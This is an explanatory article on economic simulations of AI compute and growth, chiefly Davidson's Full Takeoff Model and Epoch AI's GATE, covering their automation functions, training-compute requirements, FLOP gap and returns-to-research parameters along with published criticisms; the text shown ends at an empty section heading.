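# Simulations of AI compute and economic growth: calibration, sensitivity and criticism

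## What these simulations are and how they work

Simulations of AI compute and economic growth are quantitative models of a feedback loop. Spending on computing power makes artificial intelligence (AI) more capable, AI takes over work that people now do, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Two models cover the whole loop, from computer chips to world output and back. Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The research group Epoch AI, which had written the FTM's code, published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in 2025.

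Such models can produce growth of 20% or 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and many economists expect AI to change that rate very little. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year, while others find growth above 30% a year plausible.

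Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) got very different results from a single model by changing inputs such as how many tasks AI affects and how widely firms use it. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

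Growth at the high end is usually called explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined it as gross world product (GWP) growing 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. If the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, had happened ten times faster, it would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

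### Why labour that can be built changes growth

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from what it has. A standard one is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever lets the same machines and workers produce more, above all better technology.

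If α = 0.3, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Doubling it again adds another 23%, but takes twice as many new machines. Even a hundredfold increase in capital, with the same workforce, only about quadruples output. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion go to the people who can use them best, but after ten billion, the next billion hardly matter, because a laptop needs somebody to work on it. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because the exponents add up to one, and a hundredfold increase in both gives a hundredfold increase in output.

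Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that investment can increase it, but investment cannot increase the human workforce in the same way. AI that can do a person's job would make labour accumulable too. Reinvested output could then increase both capital (K) and labour (L), so the diminishing returns from increasing capital alone would no longer apply.

How fast such an economy would grow depends on what a digital worker costs, that is, enough running AI to do one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu worked this out with technology frozen, a labour exponent of 0.7 and US figures for capital and workforce. If the economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in machines and digital workers, growth exceeds 30% a year when a digital worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7). At a saving rate of 20% the threshold is $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also $15,000, which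 they got by combining hardware prices at the time with a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is the unit in which computation is counted.)

The result only just meets the threshold for explosive growth. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations per second, which is within the range of published estimates, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices used in the calculation. But they estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every 2.5 years, and at that rate prices fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand. It shows that ordinary saving rates and conceivable costs are enough for explosive growth, but it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of future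 growth.

Technology is fixed in that example. If output also funds research, growth can keep speeding up. Suppose 1% more of every accumulable input directly raises output by β%, and 1% more research input eventually raises TFP by λ/φ percent, where φ reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. If β + λ/φ is greater than 1, output rises by a larger percentage than the inputs did, so each round of reinvestment is proportionally bigger than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as the best available estimate of λ/φ for the whole US economy. With that value, the condition holds for any β above 0.68, and β is around 1 if investment can increase every input.

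*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, reaches a similar view. It adds that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not be.

The argument also has a historical version. On one prominent account, growth accelerated for most of the past 10,000 years because new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then came up with more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, and growth since 1900 has been roughly steady. AI workers would restore the loop. Davidson finds this persuasive, though he notes that the pre-modern data are very uncertain and that many economists instead explain the Industrial Revolution as a one-off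 structural change. That explanation gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

All of these arguments are simplest when AI can do every task. While some tasks still need people, investment can increase only part of the labour supply, and the human tasks can hold back the automated ones. The FTM and GATE are attempts to simulate this period of partial automation.

### Once round the loop

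In *GATE*, the economy can raise its stock of computation each year by investing in more chips, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. Better chip designs give more FLOP per dollar only on chips bought from then on, while better algorithms also make existing chips more useful. *GATE* combines these improvements into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by an efficiency factor for algorithms, so doubling either one doubles effective compute.

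Effective compute then has two uses, training and inference. Training creates an AI model and uses compute once, after which the model can be copied any number of times. Inference means running the model, which uses compute every time. More training widens the range of work AI can do, while more inference mainly allows more copies to run. Extra inference can also give a model more time to reason, so that it can manage somewhat harder tasks than its training alone would allow.

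According to its documentation, Epoch AI's model links training compute to automation by ranking all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI. Below some threshold, increasing training compute automates no additional tasks. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. The modellers do not specify where real tasks fall in this ranking.

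Inference supplies the digital workers. For any task AI can do, their number is the computation devoted to that task divided by the computation needed to match one person at it. If matching one person takes 10^22 FLOP a year, for instance, then 10^28 FLOP a year is equivalent to a million workers. These join the human workforce, and people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain. (That is the default; users can switch the movement off.)

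The production function comes next, in a slightly longer form:

Y = A·T^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ

F stands for inputs in fixed supply, such as land, and μ for their importance. T replaces plain labour and combines the amounts of every task the economy performs, whether done by humans or digitally, so that plenty of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A million extra digital accountants therefore do little for an economy short of nurses. Output Y goes to consumption, ordinary capital and AI, and the share spent on AI starts the next round.

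Davidson's model contains the same loop and a second, shorter one inside it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. AI takes over tasks in all three. Better AI therefore speeds up the research that produces better AI, even before the whole economy grows.

The FTM can be used to estimate roughly how much feedback from automation shortens the transition to AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson describes the transition in terms of distance and speed. The distance is the factor by which training compute must grow between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and the speed is how quickly training compute grows. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if only human effort and human spending drive it, and about five if AI takes over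 part of the work in research and in the wider economy.

### Where the models came from

Economists were writing about machine labour and growth well before modern AI. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which was about 40% at the time. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation that includes looms and steam engines. Their central warning, based on William Baumol's "cost disease", was that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve, however good machines become at everything else. Both the FTM and GATE include this limit.

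The computing side comes from a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's. It used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, by which she meant AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year. Her forecast extrapolated trends in chip prices and spending up to that point. Davidson added an economy in which AI raises output and speeds up research before it reaches full automation. Although he kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, his median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043 instead of 2053. He attributes about six years of the difference to the help from earlier AI.

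Epoch AI ran the simulations for the report and put an adjustable version online, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Later in 2023, two of its researchers, Erdil and Besiroglu, published a review of the case for explosive growth and the objections to it. They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warned against putting much confidence in that number.

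*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) focuses on how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work.) If there is a long tail of very difficult tasks, output and wages can both keep rising at about their historical pace. If the tail is short and AI automates it within five years, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, and output can take off once enough work is automated. GATE followed in March 2025. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it, thought its main contribution was to combine a compute-based account of AI development, a link from compute to automation, and a growth model in which investment responds to the expected gains from AI. Except for the last element, his description also fits much of the FTM.

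Several related models appeared in 2026. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general result that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback through research and the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without bound in finite time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a model of climate and the economy. In that model, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls as research gets harder, then rises as automation spreads. The 2026 scenarios from Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 and do not separate computing power from other capital, so they are more a way of comparing assumptions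 than a successor to GATE.

### How the FTM and GATE differ

| | FTM (2023) | GATE (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides investment | Davidson sets growth rates for spending, which rise once AI's economic potential becomes obvious | An imagined social planner chooses investment to maximise people's long-run welfare, with full knowledge of the future |
| General productivity (TFP) | Grows at a rate set in advance | Constant |
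| What counts as a task | Cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value; machines do a separate, fixed set | All labour tasks, with no division into cognitive and physical |
| Who does AI research | People and, increasingly, AI | Money buys research; AI helps only by raising output |
| Main results reported | Years from 20% to 100% automation, date of full cognitive automation, paths of GDP, hardware and software | Paths of growth, consumption, investment, compute use and automation |

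Some of these choices matter a great deal, including which tasks each model lets AI automate. Davidson counts everything a plumber's brain does as cognitive work, including making sense of what the plumber sees, but leaves out the pipe-fitting. In GATE, enough computation can replace the whole plumber, without the cost of a robot. GATE is therefore more aggressive about automating physical work.

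GATE is more cautious than the FTM about research. In the FTM, AI researchers can improve AI software quickly while the rest of the economy barely grows. Potlogea and Ho note that GATE effectively rules this out, because the whole economy would have to grow at absurd rates for algorithms to improve, say, a thousandfold in a year. Neither model lets AI speed up technological progress in general, including in fields such as medicine or materials, and this omission lowers growth in both.

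Epoch AI presents GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's structure and chosen numbers do, and not as its own forecasts of what will happen. The modellers trust the broad patterns far more than the figures. The launch announcement for *GATE* (2025) reported growth at 2 to 20 times its recent average during automation, but advised against reading such results as precise predictions. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Their lessons are qualitative: growth could accelerate well before AI can do everything, and the prospect of automation could justify far more investment in AI than the world now makes. Both depend on GATE's openly stated assumption that, with enough computation and research, every task can eventually be automated.

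Davidson came closer to a forecast. He adjusted the spread of results from the FTM by eye for things the model leaves out, such as delays in putting AI to use, and published his own probabilities. His median for the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was three years, about the same as the simulation's, but he gave more weight to both very fast and very slow transitions. He described these probabilities as "still massively in flux".

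## How much compute it takes to automate work

The FTM and GATE both use a rule that converts training compute into the share of tasks AI can do. Nobody has measured this relationship, because most of the automation it covers has not happened yet. The modellers therefore assumed a simple shape for it, set by two numbers. The training requirement is the effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every task (every cognitive task in the FTM). The FLOP gap is the distance between the compute at which automation takes off and the training requirement. It is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a gap of 4 means the training requirement is 10,000 times the compute at which automation takes off.

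### The automation function

In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do is a function f of effective compute C:

- f(C) = f₀ when C is at or below T/10^Δ
- f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)]/Δ when C lies between T/10^Δ and T
- f(C) = 1 when C is above T

T is the training requirement, Δ is the FLOP gap, f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start, and the logarithms are to base 10. The share starts to rise at T/10^Δ, the takeoff threshold.

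Epoch AI set f₀, the starting level of automation, at 10%. Computing's share of world output rose from nothing to about 0.1% by the 2000s, which corresponds to roughly 10% automation in GATE's production function. A study of automation between 1987 and 2017 suggested a similar figure. The 10% therefore mostly reflects computing that predates modern AI.

The default training requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, and the simulation starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, the estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. The distance between them is 10.8 orders of magnitude. Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of this distance, 55% by default, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so automation takes off near 10^30.6 FLOP. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks, and AI can do half of them at about 10^33.2 FLOP.

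Because the gap is a fraction of the distance, changing the training requirement for full automation also moves the takeoff threshold, but by less. Lowering the requirement to 10^33 reduces it by a factor of about 3,000, but reduces the takeoff threshold by a factor of only about 40.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Distance from the 2025 run (orders of magnitude) | FLOP gap at 55% | Takeoff threshold (FLOP) | Tasks automated per tenfold increase |
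|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 (low end of GATE's range) | 7.3 | 4.0 | 10^29.0 | 22% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10.8 | 5.9 | 10^30.6 | 15% |
| 10^41 (high end) | 15.3 | 8.4 | 10^32.6 | 11% |

The C in the formula is more than training compute, since GATE also gives credit for inference. If C_T is the largest training run, then

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where ι is how many times its minimum inference a model may use, and m is how many orders of magnitude of inference it takes to replace one of training. By default ι can go up to 10^5 and m is 2, so inference can stand in for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. Four of the five orders of magnitude of inference come from letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts. The fifth comes from giving up "overtraining", which means spending extra on training to make a model cheaper to run. With the full allowance, a training run of 10^28.1 FLOP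 is enough for automation to take off, and one of 10^34 is enough for AI to do every task.

The allowance makes hard tasks possible but increases the inference compute they need. If a task calls for 100 times more training than the largest run so far, a digital worker doing it needs 100², or 10,000, times the usual inference. The hardest task normally takes 10^24 FLOP a year per worker. With the allowance at its limit, it takes 10^29, which is ten times all the inference compute available at the start of the simulation. In GATE, AI can therefore be capable of every task well before there is enough compute to use it for all of them.

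### Where the training requirement comes from

GATE's default and range both come from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors. *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She then allowed for algorithms improving over time.

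The second step is by far the most uncertain. Cotra took a weighted average of several anchors. They range from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years, to the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The anchors in between are the compute needed to train a brain-sized network in the usual way, which depends heavily on the "horizon", meaning how long the network must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Going from a ten-second horizon to a one-month horizon adds about five orders of magnitude.

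Davidson adjusted these numbers slightly in his report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra's estimates were for transformative AI, and Davidson assumed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need ten times more compute. He also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. His median was about 10^36 FLOP.

Reviewers have criticized the anchors. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report doubted that brains are a good guide at all, because artificial networks have less noise and faster serial processing. The reviewer would not have been surprised if such networks could match a brain with 1% as many connections. In a review of Cotra's work, Jennifer Lin questioned the use of evolution as an upper limit. Researchers could repeat evolution's search only if they could specify a set of designs that contains a successful one and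 that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that.

Astral Codex Ten returned to the subject in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which found that the choice of anchors had mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This eases concern about Cotra's weights, but it doesn't independently support the brain comparison, which the remaining anchor still relies on.

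GATE also seems to use inconsistent units. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates are for training with 2020 algorithms. GATE measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025, and its explanation of the default includes no conversion. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, algorithms have recently become about three times more efficient each year. Five years at that rate is a factor of about 240, so Cotra's number would be closer to 10^34 in GATE's units. That would lower the takeoff threshold from 10^30.6 to about 10^29.5.

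### Where the FLOP gap comes from

*GATE* describes the evidence for the FLOP gap as weak. Epoch AI started from studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about ten years. On the trend Epoch AI assumed, compute grows by five orders of magnitude in ten years, which takes the largest run to about 10^30.5 FLOP. The gap from there to 10^36.5 is 55% of the total distance. This default is in effect a forecast of when automation will take off, converted into FLOP. At the low end of the range, 40%, two orders of magnitude of compute could take AI from insignificance to half of all work. At the high end, 80%, takeoff is only two orders of magnitude away.

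Davidson's best guess for the FTM is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. His report for Open Philanthropy draws on several kinds of evidence:

- **Existing AI.** Davidson thought that 10^27 effective FLOP, 300 times the largest run at the time, would still not be enough for 20% of tasks. With a training requirement of 10^36, the gap must then be under 9.
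- **Language models.** GPT-3 used about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude.
- **Brain size.** A brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolated (he says "heroically"), a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A network ten times larger might need 100 times more training, so this suggests a gap of about 2.
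- **Horizons.** If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than 5.

He also expected the gap to be narrower because it is hard to automate only part of a job. If firms must redesign their workflows before they can use a limited AI, the first AI worth that trouble may be close to one that can do the whole job.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rated this evidence a high-severity problem. The gap is supposed to measure the difference between the easiest and the hardest valuable tasks for AI. The reviewer pictured a relief map on which each region is a kind of work, its area is the market value of that work, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest points. How quickly AI improves at one kind of work is little evidence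 of the gap's size, since AI has already overtaken the best people in some fields while barely starting in others.

The reviewer also pointed out that the brain-size figure is a lower bound. Averaging several lower bounds makes no sense, because the true figure must be at least as high as the highest of them. The spread among language tasks alone suggests a gap of more than 4, and training by trial and error, as with game-playing systems, can add another 4 or more. If the economy needs both, the gap could exceed 8. This seems right, and it makes Davidson's 4 look low for his own definition of the gap. The reviewer nevertheless thought the real transition might well be faster than in the FTM, because a new algorithmic trick could make the compute thresholds irrelevant.

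### Why a narrower gap delays full automation

In the FTM, a narrower gap delays full automation if the training requirement stays the same. Suppose the requirement is 10^36 FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once training runs reach 10^32 FLOP, and it then helps with the rest of the increase by doing part of the research and raising output. With a gap of two, AI reaches 20% only at 10^34 FLOP, so people have to cover another two orders of magnitude with little help. Investment also picks up later, because spending in the FTM accelerates when AI can do about 6% of tasks. The final stretch is then very fast, but not fast enough to make up for the late start.

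The effect should be weaker in GATE, where AI speeds up research only by raising output and the planner invests in advance.

The FTM's dates respond little to large changes in the training requirement. Davidson's table in the Open Philanthropy report gives 2038 for full automation of cognitive work with a requirement of about 10^33 and a gap of 3, and 2050 with a requirement of about 10^39 and a gap of 6. The millionfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by only 12 years, partly because the wider gap lets AI start helping earlier.

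One criticism of the FTM is that widening the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them can make the easiest tasks easier. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps and continues below the 20% mark with steps of the same size, so AI can do 5% of tasks nine and a half steps below the full training requirement and the very first tasks at ten and a half. Suppose somebody decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they thought, but does not change their mind about the first 20%. They would raise the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude. The FTM then lowers the threshold for 5% automation from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP, and the acceleration in spending comes about two and a half years earlier.

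Davidson's defence is that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That is a reasonable general expectation, but it does not help someone who has learned something only about the hardest tasks. The problem can be fixed easily by setting the thresholds below 20% as fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, so that the early milestones no longer move.

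A second criticism concerns Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower transition comes earlier. This follows from the equations when only the gap changes, but in the real world whatever widens the gap may change other things too. Practical bottlenecks, for instance, might also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers and make it uneconomic to replace training with heavy inference. When all of these change together, the FTM produces a transition that is both slower and later. The result is best read as describing the effect of one input to the FTM, not as a reason to shorten timelines on evidence of a slow transition.

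### How the thresholds compare with AI in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, ten times GATE's starting value. Developers rarely publish these figures, so newer models may have used more. Much larger runs are also becoming possible. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

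These are physical FLOP, whereas GATE's thresholds are in effective FLOP. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, effective training compute grows 10.7 times a year, from 3.6 times more computation and three times better algorithms. Two years of such growth from GATE's starting point gives about 6×10^27 effective FLOP at the end of 2026, or nearly 2×10^30 with the full inference allowance. The default takeoff threshold is about 3.6×10^30. By this rough estimate, automation would take off in the first half of 2027 under GATE's default settings, so what AI has done so far is a weak test of those settings.

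The low setting of 10^33 is easier to test. It implies that compute passed its takeoff threshold in late 2025 and that AI can already do almost 40% of all work, including physical work, which is hard to believe.

For cognitive work alone, the estimated training requirement depends on how one measures automation. If one thinks AI was already capable of 1% to 10% of AI research tasks in 2025, refitting the FTM to that judgement lowers the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32. Revenue suggests much less automation. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, put the leading AI companies' annual revenue at around $20 billion. Revenue understates what customers gain, and firms take time to adopt new tools, but a 25-fold difference is large for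 those two factors to explain. The training requirement therefore remains very uncertain, even with six more years of evidence than Cotra had.

The AI Futures Project bases its compute requirement on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, rather than on the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The modellers extrapolate METR's trend and guess what task length would be enough to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The requirement is the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length. In early 2026 the leading models were close to completing tasks that take a day, and they have since passed that point.

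Measured task lengths are better evidence than comparisons with brains, because they describe AI systems that exist. But extrapolating from them introduces a large uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one input, which sets whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The method also gives a threshold only for coding, whereas GATE needs a curve from 10% to 100% of the economy's work.

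Benchmark indices might eventually help to fill in that curve. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests on a single scale, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for it from November 2026. An index like this can show how capability rises with compute, but somebody would still have to work out what share of paid work each score corresponds to.

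### What a single ranking of tasks hides

AI's abilities have been much more uneven than a single ranking of tasks suggests. AI can finish a day's programming but cannot reliably clear a table, which almost any adult can do. *GATE* lists its failure to distinguish cognitive from manual work among its main limitations. A lack of robots or training data may also prevent some tasks from being automated, however much compute is available, and the ranking accounts for neither.

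Both models also keep the list of tasks fixed. If people move into new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, AI that can do every task on the original list will not have automated the whole economy. Davidson suggested including such work in the training requirement. But the requirement would then depend on which new tasks appear before full automation, and therefore on the length of the transition, which the FTM is supposed to predict.

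GATE also measures compute on a single scale, which hides differences between kinds of algorithmic progress. Some techniques, such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones. In GATE, such an improvement would count as progress towards automating the hardest tasks.

Other advances matter more at larger scales. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments the reviewer cites, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It would grow by a further factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, and a fixed efficiency multiplier doesn't capture this growth. A few more advances like the transformer would bring full automation much closer than estimates based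 on effective compute imply.

*GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 FLOP, far above that range, so most of the difference would have to come from better algorithms and heavier inference. With the full inference allowance and a 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, GATE's default maximum, full automation still takes a physical training run of about 10^30 FLOP.

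## How research spending improves chips and algorithms

Adding chips alone is unlikely to meet GATE's training requirement, so the simulations need a rule for how much research spending improves efficiency. The rule is short, but there is little evidence for most of its numbers.

### The law of motion

*GATE* adapts a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for productivity in the economy as a whole. For software, it is

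growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ(S)

S is software efficiency, meaning how much one FLOP achieves compared with early 2025, and I is yearly spending on software research. Hardware follows the same formula with its own numbers, and its efficiency is the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. The other terms work as follows:

- **λ** sets how much faster progress goes when spending rises. The default is 0.14, so doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only 10%, for example from 70% a year to 77%. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some of the extra money goes into higher pay.
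- **φ** sets how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. If φ is 0.32, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 20%.
- **θ** is a scaling constant. Epoch AI chose it so that growth starts at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.
- **Λ** slows progress as efficiency approaches a ceiling, S_max. It equals (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S₀), where S₀ is the starting level, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling.

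Λ begins to slow growth immediately. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, a tenfold gain covers a quarter of the logarithmic distance to the ceiling and lowers the growth rate by a quarter.

If spending grows at a steady rate and there is no ceiling on efficiency, efficiency growth settles at the rate where rising spending exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each 1% rise in spending then goes with a λ/φ percent rise in efficiency. The ratio λ/φ is the return to research.

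When greater efficiency increases the research input, a ratio of 1 is the threshold above which progress accelerates. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. With a ratio of 1.25, doubling the researchers eventually gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and so 1.25 more doublings of researchers. The next round gives 1.56 doublings, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. With a ratio of 0.44, the rounds give 0.44, 0.19 and 0.08 doublings, and all later rounds together add very little.

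Epoch AI's documentation for GATE says that when returns are below 1, progress slows even if investment increases. That claim is too strong, because under the formula steadily growing spending produces steady progress at any positive ratio, at least until the ceiling matters. The threshold of 1 matters more in the FTM, where AI does research directly, than in GATE.

### Chips from 2006 to 2022

The return of 5.2 for hardware comes from Davidson. According to Epoch AI, he used data from 2006 to 2022 on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. He divided the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research inputs, measured in real dollars. The estimate's range is 4.3 to 7.1, so on this evidence hardware research has had a far higher return than research in the economy as a whole, where the usual figure is 0.32.

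Dividing growth rates gives the right answer if both series have grown steadily for long enough, but it can be badly wrong otherwise, as the chess data below show. The method also counts any gains from research in neighbouring fields as gains from chip research.

### The chess program behind the software estimate

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated returns to research for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have improved it continually since 2013. They could measure its efficiency using chess ratings, because a gain of about 100 points is equivalent to doubling the computer time. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran each day on a shared testing platform.

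The best fit was λ = 0.39 and φ = 0.48, which gives a return of about 0.83 (standard error 0.15), probably below 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) would have given 2.4, overstating the return almost threefold. This is a good reason to distrust the hardware figure of 5.2, which nobody has checked with a better method. It does not prove that the figure is too high, because the two methods nearly agree on US productivity (0.27 against 0.25).

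For the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of total improvement over a period of years. They combined it with a broad prior distribution and used the number of authors publishing on the subject as the research input.

| Software | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
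| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

GATE's default of 1.25 is a rough central value for this spread, not an estimate for any one kind of software. Computer chess, the domain with the best data, gives a return below 1, while the central estimates above 1 all come from domains with very little data. But computer vision and reinforcement learning are much closer to modern AI than chess programs are, so it isn't obvious which evidence should count for more.

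Even large datasets can be of little use for telling λ and φ apart. US productivity and the number of US researchers have both risen so smoothly since 1948 that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculated that 67 years of these data provide about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. They could not rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). They could rule this out for Stockfish (p = 0.004), although allowing for the effect of testing improved predictions only slightly.

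### One model, two returns to research

Epoch AI rounded the Stockfish estimate of λ to 0.4 and multiplied it by 0.35 to convert money into research input. Higher demand pushes up prices, so 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more input. This gives λ = 0.14, which GATE uses for both software and hardware. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but Erdil and colleagues counted tests rather than people, so a conversion from money to labour may not be appropriate for their estimate.

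GATE's paper and its online documentation differ on φ. For software, the paper lists λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, which imply a return of 0.44. The documentation lists a return of 1.25 with the same λ, which implies that φ is 0.11. For hardware, the paper's numbers imply a return of 1.8, while the documentation gives 5.2.

The difference comes from the order of the steps. In the paper, φ is 0.4 divided by 1.25, the value of λ before the conversion. The factor of 0.35 then lowers λ but does not change φ. This order makes sense if 1.25 is the return to research input, since the return to money should then be lower, while the documentation's numbers make sense if 1.25 is already the return to money. The second interpretation is easier to defend for hardware, where Davidson measured inputs in dollars, than for software, where Erdil and colleagues counted tests and authors.

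The paper's return of 0.44 is below the threshold of 1, while the documentation's return of 1.25 is above it. If research spending grows by 30% a year, software efficiency grows in the long run by about 12% a year with the paper's return (1.3^0.44 = 1.12) and about 39% with the documentation's (1.3^1.25 = 1.39), again ignoring the ceiling.

The two versions diverge slowly, though, because both start from growth of 70% a year. If spending rises 30% a year and the default ceiling applies, the formula, applied in yearly steps, gives about a 27-fold gain in ten years with the paper's numbers and a 60-fold gain with the documentation's. The two results differ by about a third of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the eight orders of magnitude in GATE's range for the training requirement. Without a ceiling, the gains would be about 43-fold and 140-fold. The choice of version therefore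 matters more in long simulations and in those with a high ceiling.

### How far efficiency can rise

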